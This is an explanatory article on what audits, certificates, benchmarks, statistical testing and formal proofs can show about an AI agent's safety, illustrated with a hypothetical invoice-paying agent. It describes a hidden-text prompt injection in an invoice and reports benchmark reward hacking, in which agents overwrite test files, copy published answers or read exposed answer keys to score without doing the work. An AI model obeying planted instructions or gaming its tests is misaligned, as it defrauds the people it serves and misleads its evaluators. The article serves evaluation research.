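# Can independent assurance evidence show that an AI agent is safe or correct?

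## What is independent assurance evidence, and what is it asked to show?

Assurance evidence is any report, score, certificate or record that one party offers to others as a reason to trust a claim about a system. People rely on it when they cannot examine something themselves, such as the wiring of a kettle or the accounts of a listed company. Companies that sell AI agents now offer it too. For example, CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported that BlackLine, whose software uses AI agents to run financial operations, had earned a certificate called AIUC-1.

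Assurance evidence is independent when it comes from a third party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a third party as a person or organisation that is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in using the product. This definition excludes an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control, and a buyer who reviews the product before purchase.

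### Agents and the models inside them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting with limited human supervision. It contains a model, a trained network that takes in text or images and returns text. On its own, the model keeps nothing between requests and cannot change anything in the outside world. Engineers turn the model into an agent by writing software around it, called a scaffold or harness.

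A hypothetical agent reads a company's invoices and issues payments. From a scanned invoice, its model can generate the text "pay Hartley Paper €1,840", but no money moves until other parts of the agent act on that text. The agent has tools, which are functions for opening the mailbox, looking up purchase orders and sending payment orders to the bank. It has a memory of past invoices and its own earlier actions. Its permissions let it pay up to €5,000 without a person's approval. Its instructions, which the model receives with each task, tell it to match every invoice to a purchase order before paying. If an administrator raises the limit to €50,000, the model stays the same, but the largest single payment the agent can get wrong on its own becomes ten times bigger.

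Official and academic definitions of an agent both include the software around the model. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls agents "hybrid software systems" and notes that third parties may supply the tools, so one agent can contain the work of several companies. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends on both the model's parameters and the scaffold. A test of the model alone therefore covers only one component. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the outcome of a task, such as whether a file changed, from the model's statement that it completed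 the task. For the invoice agent, the outcome is what the bank's ledger records.

Suppose the agent also appears in a registry, a maintained public list of agents with facts about each. Its entry lists two pieces of assurance evidence: a score of 92% on a benchmark of invoice-processing tasks, and a June 2026 audit report from an outside firm. The entry gives no further detail about either. A finance director reads the entry in December and wants to know whether to let the agent pay her suppliers.

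### The kinds of evidence, and who pays for them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The 92% means that somebody ran the agent on such a set and the rule accepted 92% of its results. Developers, deployers and outside evaluators all run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every objective. Whoever runs the test normally pays for it, so a vendor has usually paid for the score in its brochure. Governments also run some tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that in July 2026 NIST opened a programme that keeps the test data hidden from developers.

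A red-team exercise is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, describes it as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities and distinguishes it from the evaluations its guidance covers. A red team working on the invoice agent would try hostile invoices rather than ordinary ones. It might hide a line of white text in a PDF telling the agent to skip the purchase order and pay at once, then check whether the payment goes through. Developers have in-house red teams, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the outside specialists who try to break safeguards.

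Outside organisations that assess AI are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation, and of the claims made about it, against criteria the auditor fixes before starting. For the invoice agent, one criterion might be the company's rule that a person approves every payment above €5,000. The auditor would then read the approval log, compare it with the bank's records and interview the staff who approve payments. The audit ends with a written report that states a conclusion. How much confidence readers can place in that conclusion, called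 the level of assurance, depends on the audit's scope, access and methods.

Audit firms do much of this work. The party that has to demonstrate compliance usually pays for it, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, which describes American testing and certification in general. A third party has no stake in the sale, but a NIST presentation points out that it has a financial interest in the assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may rubber-stamp them.

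An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something is true. The signature shows who made the statement, but not whether it is correct. The statement is called a declaration when the provider signs for its own product and a certification when a third party signs. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page that reproduces the ISO/IEC entry, adds that an attestation does not in itself provide a legal guarantee. A provider can produce a declaration without paying any outsider, and opinions differ on what one is worth. NIST advised US agencies to accept software vendors' own attestations unless a risk assessment called for more. The Defense Department, however, had set up a scheme with independent verifiers because it had judged its contractors' self-attestations unreliable, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive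 Order* (2022).

A certificate is thus a third party's attestation. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an examiner first tests, inspects or audits the product, and someone then decides whether the resulting evidence meets the requirements before anyone issues a statement, so a test alone does not include one.

For AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests the agent and issues the certificate, while the audit firm Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the detailed report. The applicant usually pays, as with an audit. KPMG (2026) mentioned more than 900 technical tests when it announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its agent platform aIQ Capture. A buyer who has only the certificate knows the decision based on those tests, but not the individual results.

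### Safe and correct

An agent is correct if it does what a stated specification requires for every input the specification covers. It is safe if it is unlikely enough to cause specified harms under specified conditions of use. An agent can have either property without the other, though sellers often treat them as the same.

Suppose the specification requires the invoice agent to pay any invoice that matches an open purchase order, using the account number printed on the invoice. A fraudster intercepts a genuine invoice, changes the account number and sends it on. The agent matches the invoice to the purchase order and pays. If it follows the rule on every invoice, it is correct but unsafe, because following the specification can send money to a fraudster.

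Now suppose a different version can only draft payments, and a clerk checks each draft against the supplier file before releasing it. This version misreads the total on one invoice in ten, so it fails its specification. But if the harm in question is incorrect payments, and the clerk reliably catches the errors, the agent is safe under those conditions. If the clerk starts approving drafts without reading them, the agent is no longer safe, even though its software hasn't changed.

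An accuracy score blurs the distinction further because it counts all failures alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point with failures that range from wrongly formatted results to deleted production databases and unauthorised purchases. Two invoice agents could both score 92%, even if all of one agent's failures were wrong date formats and all of the other's were payments to the wrong supplier. The Princeton researchers measure safety by how severe the consequences of an agent's failures are and whether it keeps to constraints set in advance, which would separate these two agents. These measures would still miss the doctored invoice, where the agent did exactly what its specification required, unless someone had written a constraint about changed account numbers.

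Correctness also depends on whose specification one uses. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a case in which the model Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the booking policy. The test marked this as a failure, although the solution met the user's need.

The finance director is usually offered a vaguer claim, such as "our agent is safe". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check this claim as it stands. A checkable claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the invoice agent, the claim could be that "between 1 July and 30 September, version 2.4 sent no payment above €5,000 that a named person had not approved beforehand". An auditor could use the bank's payment records and the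 approval system's log to determine whether this is true. The claim is much narrower than "safe", and it does not cover payment of a fraudulent invoice for €4,900.

### Presence, scope and quality

Presence means that a piece of assurance evidence exists. The registry entry lists a score and a report, so if the listing is accurate, both are present.

Scope is the version, configuration, tasks, harms and period that the evidence covers. The only information the entry gives about scope is the report's date, so the director cannot tell whether the auditors looked at the agent's payments or only at who holds passwords to the company's servers. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the problem with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however well the cord performs.

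Quality is how strongly the evidence supports its conclusion, given its method, the evaluators' access and its possible errors. Two reports can have the same scope but differ greatly in quality. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and in the end received four days, although under the evaluators' own voluntary standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio published those conditions, so readers can take them into account. A registry entry reading "externally evaluated" would not show how long the evaluation lasted. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, calls disclosure of an audit's scope and methodology "critical" because audits differ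 so much in both that readers cannot otherwise compare them.

### From the report to the claim

To get from the audit report to the belief that the agent will not send her company's money to a fraudster, the director has to accept four things:

1. The report is authentic. The named firm issued it and nobody has altered it since.
2. Its method was sound. The auditors' procedures could have found the problem if it existed.
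3. Its result holds for the deployed agent, the one that will actually pay her suppliers.
4. The result bears on the harm in question, here the loss of money to fraud.

Authenticity is the easiest to check, with a digital signature or a phone call to the firm, but confirming it does not establish any of the rest. A genuine report may describe an audit that had little chance of catching a fake supplier, because the auditor sampled twenty payments from a month with no new suppliers.

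It is harder to show that the result applies to the deployed agent, because so much of an agent lies outside the model. Zhao would have an auditor compare the records of actual runs with the documentation, checking that the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval gate, are the documented versions. The run records are needed because a configuration file shows only what the agent could do, not what it did. A NIST draft that Zhao examines covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so a vendor could document the model in full and never mention the €5,000 limit. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and the director is reading in December about an audit from June.

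The last condition is easy to overlook when the others are met. The benchmark score may be honest, carefully measured and current, but still record only how often the agent reads totals correctly, which has little to do with fraud. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by a part or a simplified version of it. Evidence may also cover the wrong period. An audit of last spring's payments verifies claims about those payments, but the director is asking about next year. ISO/IEC's vocabulary separates these two kinds of claim, using *verification* for claims about events that have already occurred and *validation* for claims about an intended future use.

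If she is 90% confident of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, she should be only about 66% confident (0.9⁴) that all four hold. If any condition fails, the agent may still be safe, but the report is no longer a reason for her to think so.

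## Can testing or proof establish that an agent is safe or correct?

The reliability of the finance director's audit report depends on the assessor's method. An assessor can run the invoice agent many times and count the failures, or try to prove mathematically that a particular failure cannot occur. Testing covers the whole agent but always leaves some doubt, which the assessor can calculate. A proof removes that doubt, but only for claims that someone has managed to state in a formal language.

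### What a clean test record shows

Tests can show that an agent is incorrect, but they can establish that it is correct only if the inputs are few enough to try them all, because correctness covers every input in the specification. For example, a single unapproved payment above €5,000 refutes the claim that an agent never makes such payments, but no number of correct payments proves it, because the agent may mishandle the next invoice. Safety only requires that failures be unlikely enough, so a clean record is some evidence of safety.

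A short calculation shows how much. Let p be the probability that the agent fails on one run, and assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on another. The agent then gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

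p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than a few dozen runs, this is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives the following results for a company that processes 10,000 invoices a day.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures this allows |
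|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

After 300 clean runs, the agent could still fail about 100 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million invoices would take about 3 million clean runs, or 300 days of the company's entire workload.

These are upper limits, and the agent may do far better. But a mediocre agent can also pass easily. One that fails on one invoice in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and would then make ten mistakes a day. Kaur makes the same calculation for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests used to test language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers in the whole test.

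The number of runs needed depends on the failure-rate limit and confidence level the assessor sets. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies trained by trial and error, needs only about 45 failure-free episodes to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The invoice agent needs about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 with one, to support the 1% limit at 95% confidence.

### When the assumptions fail

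The calculation assumes that the scoring catches every failure and that the agent behaves the same way when it is not being tested. It also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use, that the agent does not change after testing, and that nobody is trying to make it fail.

Suppose 2% of the company's invoices come from new suppliers and the agent gets half of those wrong, making 100 wrong payments a day. If the test contains only established suppliers, the agent could complete a million runs without revealing the problem. Kaur argues more generally that a clean record on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is a reason to think the two are alike. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times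 as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, because ordinary queries contain few attacks.

Independence fails when test cases are variations on a few originals. Suppose the assessor made the 300 invoices from 12 templates, with 25 variants of each. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 88 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.3%. If the variants of each template always succeed or fail together, the assessor effectively has 12 runs and a limit of 22%. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation clearly raises the limit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako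 and Zhao, 2022) models the dependence directly by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown.

When an agent changes, its old test runs may no longer count as evidence for the new version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that had covered 69 million miles without a fatality, which was enough in the example to support the safety claim. The developer then updated the software. If the assessors were certain that the new version was no worse, it needed no further driving. If they were 99% confident, it needed another 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80% it needed 170 million. Changing the model inside the invoice agent raises the same problem, and a vendor's assurance that the new model is better may not justify even 80% confidence.

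Fraudsters also make the calculation invalid, because they do not pick invoices at random. If one invoice layout in a million fools the agent, a fraudster who finds it can use it every day. Fraudsters can also keep trying, and their chance of success then depends on whether they lose their progress when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* for dangerous tasks that take an agent several steps, and the same mathematics applies to a four-step fraud. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 1% of the time and the fraudster has 100 tries in total. His chance of completing the fraud is about one in a million if every failure sends him back to the beginning, and 1.8% if he keeps the steps he has completed.

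The same test record can support different claims depending on how much progress a failure erases. In one example, an assessor runs ten tests at each of four steps, and the agent never gets past any of them. This record supports a claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk of the agent completing all four steps stays within 1% over 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if it erases none. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the starting points the assessor prepared, and the tests do not check this assumption.

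Assessors can also try to break the agent, and may learn much more per trial than from ordinary runs. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that single result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without harm in an ordinary test designed to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. But the assessor needs to know both percentages, which requires trying the same attack on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the last.

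### Very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and trains long before AI agents. The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software met it. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure, they gave the probability of another t failure-free hours as t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

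In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the bugs that cause the most failures turn up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each fix may also introduce a new bug, which only more testing would reveal.

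Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-record formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those if none occurred.

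According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

One mistake per million invoices is a much more modest target. An assessor can run copies of the invoice agent in parallel against a simulated bank, at a speed no test driver could match. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which takes one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second per test, could be tested to their target in 1.32 years. But they noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Software could do the checking only if it already had the right answers. A clerk who spent one minute on each of 3 million payments would need 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work.

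### Starting from prior evidence

The calculations so far use only the test results, but an assessor often knows more, such as how the developer built the system. Bayesian inference lets the assessor use this knowledge to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then revise these probabilities as results come in. The result is also easier to interpret, because a Bayesian 95% is the probability that the agent's failure rate is below the limit. In the clean-record formula, 95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

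The difficulty is that after a test with no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few assessors could defend a complete set. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states only how confident she is (θ) that the failure rate is at or below the developer's target (ε). The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and takes the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a clean record, that means putting probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the limit she wants to establish, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean runs, her confidence that the failure rate is below p is at least

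θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues assumed a safety target 100 times better than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the developer had met this target would need 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. If she were only 10% confident, she would need 476 million. On the same assumptions, showing that the invoice agent's failure rate is below one in a million would take about 755,000 clean runs with 90% prior confidence, or 5.2 million with 10%.

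Much then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered basing it on the developer's track record. With no prior knowledge of the success rate, n successes in n earlier projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so ten successes would give 92%. But this reasoning applies only if each earlier product met the same target, which few developers can show, and the new product is similar enough to the old ones.

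If the assessor's only prior evidence concerns the developer's target, the method cannot support a claim that the car is better than that target, however far it drives without a failure. A failure also increases the mileage required. With one fatality and a somewhat stricter limit, the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million under classical statistics.

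The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a car's safety monitor that can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessment can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An invoice log that only counts "errors" has the same defect, because it doesn't distinguish delaying a genuine payment from paying a fraudster, which is much more serious.

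Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Such a subsystem is small enough for engineers to examine with conventional methods, including proof.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. For the invoice agent's payment gate, the theorem could be that, for any order and any approval log, the gate releases a payment above €5,000 only if the log shows that a named person approved it beforehand. The proof covers every possible log, which testing could never do.

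Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate of this kind in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. When a model proposes a tool call, software outside the model intercepts it and collects the relevant facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events. The model's own statement that a customer has agreed does not count. The call goes through only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies and all the necessary facts are available. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example to require approval before payment or to allow an operation only once. The researchers proved that the gate's decision matches the mathematical meaning of its rules for every possible history.

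They then tested it with five models on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it, as the proof guarantees. When the gate told them which rule they had broken, they completed about as many tasks as they did without it. In a separate test with hostile instructions, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But that deployment gave the agents no permission to change anything, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

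The guarantee covers only the rules that the researchers formalised, which were the parts of the simulated companies' written policies that a gate on tool calls could enforce. A proof about these rules cannot rule out breaches of the rest of the policy. A language model judge found breaches of the full policy in 9.7% of episodes without the gate and 6.5% with the gate and its feedback, though both figures are rough because the judge makes mistakes.

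Translating policies into rules introduces its own errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for tool calls, then checked the drafts automatically, without a theorem prover. Only 10 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 5 of 53 for a retailer passed these checks. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action had become a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication. A gate that correctly enforced this rule would have prevented the agent from using any tool.

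Rules that faithfully translate a policy can still allow harm. On a set of banking tasks, the gate built by Yu and colleagues blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 trials, the agent sent the money the attacker had demanded to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gate also refused a genuine payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, also warns that its rules are an executable specification and do not prove that the policy is complete.

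The invoice agent's specification has a gap like this. Even an agent proven to follow it would pay a fraudster who altered the account number on an invoice. The company could require the number to match its supplier file, and an engineer could prove that the gate enforces this, but the guarantee would depend on the file being correct. If a fraudster had already persuaded a clerk to change the number in the file, the gate would allow the payment even though the proof was valid.

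Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match reality. For Sankar and colleagues, the description matches only if the facts that reach the gate are accurate and every tool call that matters passes through it. An agent that could also log in to the bank's website would bypass the gate. The theorem requires only that the log show an approval for each payment, so it would still hold if a clerk approved payments without reading them.

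Proof therefore suits the parts of an agent whose rules people can state exactly in terms of recorded facts. These rules include permissions, payment limits, the order of steps and a ban on paying the same invoice twice. Reading scanned invoices needs testing, because a proof would require a formal definition of which patterns of pixels mean "€1,840", and nobody has one that covers every crumpled or badly printed page.

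A proven gate can still reduce the money lost to the model's errors. The €5,000 limit alone does not cap the total loss, because the agent could make 1,000 wrong payments of €4,900. If the gate also caps unapproved payments at €50,000 a day, the company cannot lose more than that a day through them, whatever the model does. The director can then decide whether that loss is acceptable without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

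### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some authors argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) both draw on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines a property of behaviour as one that any two programs computing the same thing either both have or both lack, and a trivial property as one that every program has or none does.

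The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever pays an unapproved invoice. For any program Q, we could write a new program that simulates Q and pays an unapproved invoice only if Q stops. Running the checker on the new program would then show whether Q stops. Since this would work for every Q, it would contradict Turing's result, so the checker cannot exist.

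This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about a particular program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that the theorem concerns deciding the question for every program, and that some individual programs may be easy to decide. Engineers can write the payment gate so that a proof is possible, and reject any version for which they can't find one. They can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as it never approves a bad program. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a call to the bank.

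The theorem also does not settle the question for every AI model. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* treats a model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. But a model with fixed parameters and a cap on the length of its input and output always stops, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input, though this would take far more computing power than is practical. A permission gate avoids the difficulty because it checks each payment as the model proposes it, so nobody has to predict what the model will propose.

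## What does a benchmark score show about an agent?

The failure-rate limits calculated above assumed that the agent succeeded at every task marked as passed, which is wrong for many published benchmarks. The invoice agent's 92% could be too high or too low even if nobody lied about it.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a benchmark score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the tasks if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the benchmark marks a task as passed if and only if the agent has completed it.

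Suppose every invoice in the test prints its total in the bottom right corner. An agent that copies whatever number is in that corner will pass even if it can't read an invoice, so the test lacks task validity. Now suppose the correct total is 1,840 and the scoring software accepts any reply that contains "1,840". An agent that answers "the total is not 1,840" will also pass, so the test lacks outcome validity.

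Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers, for example, whether the designers kept the answers out of the agent's reach, cleared data left over from the previous task, and prevented an agent from passing by listing every possible answer. A third part covers reporting, including what the designers disclose about the test's weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had flaws in reporting.

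The best-known flaw was in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the scoring rule checked only that the booking database was unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on the model GPT-4o. An invoice benchmark would have the same defect if it scored fraudulent invoices only by checking that no money moved, because an agent that did nothing would pass all of those.

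Other flaws were larger. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, the agent could overwrite the files that tested its work, so it could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench tested programs for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in those inputs, not their shape or layout in memory. As a result, it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

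Benchmark errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks rely on live websites. When the benchmark was audited, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, which understated one agent's performance on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Wrong answer keys have the same effect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. An agent that answered all 99 questions correctly would therefore score about 84%.

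Designers can fix much of this once they know about it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. For one type of attack, it counted a success whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Repairs guided by the checklist reduced the benchmark's overstatement by 33 points. Scores from before and after such a repair are not comparable, even though they carry the same benchmark name.

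### Shortcuts in the test environment

An agent under test can usually read files, run programs and search the web, and any of these may let it pass without doing the task. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the absence of such shortcuts "protocol validity". A score supports a claim about an ability only if the whole test set-up makes that ability necessary to pass.

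They found a shortcut in 24 of the 36 long research and engineering tasks in AutoLab, one of the benchmarks they examined.

| Where the shortcut lay | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring procedure | 11 | A sorting program is timed five times on the same input, so it could store its answer after the first |
| Information that should have been hidden | 8 | The correct answers to the final test sit in a folder the agent can open |
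| A published answer | 4 | The best known solution is public |
| A predictable pattern in the test data | 1 | The data for a search engine always have the same shape |
| No shortcut found | 12 | |

An agent does not always use a shortcut that is available to it. In one task, the agent had to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 numbers in order. It submitted the published 60-comparison solution, with no sign of a search, and got full marks. In another task, the agent could have read the expected results, but it ignored them and wrote a genuine program. The paper's abstract mentions "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, where reward hacking means earning a score without doing the intended work. The detailed audit supports the claim of exposures for all 24 of these tasks, but supports the claim of reward hacking for only some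 of them.

If someone has checked the record of a run and found real work, that run's result counts as evidence about that agent. But the test is still flawed, even if current agents behave honestly. The next version of the agent may be better at exploring its surroundings. It could find the stored answers and score higher without being better at the task, and anyone comparing the two scores would mistake the increase for progress. Developers who train agents to raise their scores make this more likely. Shao and colleagues therefore want the test itself repaired by keeping answers on a separate system, drawing fresh secret inputs for every timed run and clearing stored data between runs. They also want a new audit whenever the tasks, the agents or the scoring change.

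Shortcuts can greatly raise an agent's score. On Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs passed because of a shortcut. In most of these, the agent found the paper that the problem came from and copied its solution. In a comparable set of runs without access to the source, scores were 0.447 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent can also receive marks for work it hasn't done. On WildClawBench, one agent read a book chapter, stopped before writing the requested summary, and received full marks for an empty file.

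These counts depend on a language model that Shao and colleagues used as a judge. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it detected 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, so the true number of copied answers may be higher. Frontier Science and AutoLab had by far the highest rates of the benchmarks examined. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and five had no confirmed cases, although four of those five were internal test suites that outsiders cannot inspect.

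### Can the errors be multiplied together?

If a benchmark has several flaws, a reader would like one number for how much of the score to believe. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a formula for it. Caban divides an evaluation into three stages and gives each a validity between 0 and 1. V₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability in question, V₂ how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ how well the judging matches an independent standard. The validity of the whole evaluation then satisfies

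V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% is left.

Caban rightly calls this a heuristic, not a theorem. Suppose the three numbers are the shares of tasks that each stage handles properly. The share of tasks that are sound at every stage could then range from 25%, if the flaws fall on different tasks, to 70%, if they overlap as much as possible. The product, 42%, assumes the flaws are independent, so it is not an upper limit in general. The three quantities are also measured in different ways, which makes it hard to say what their product is a percentage of. A low validity also doesn't indicate whether the score is too high or too low, because a task that everyone passes and a broken task that nobody can pass reduce it equally.

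Caban's inputs are also weak. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because the do-nothing agent passed 38% of tasks, but that figure is for the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the share of impossible retail tasks at 6%, which would give 0.94 by the same rule. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, Caban takes V₁ from a finding that better tests changed 41% of the leaderboard rankings. Zhu and colleagues give 24% for the same benchmark, and neither figure measures the share of tasks that were invalid.

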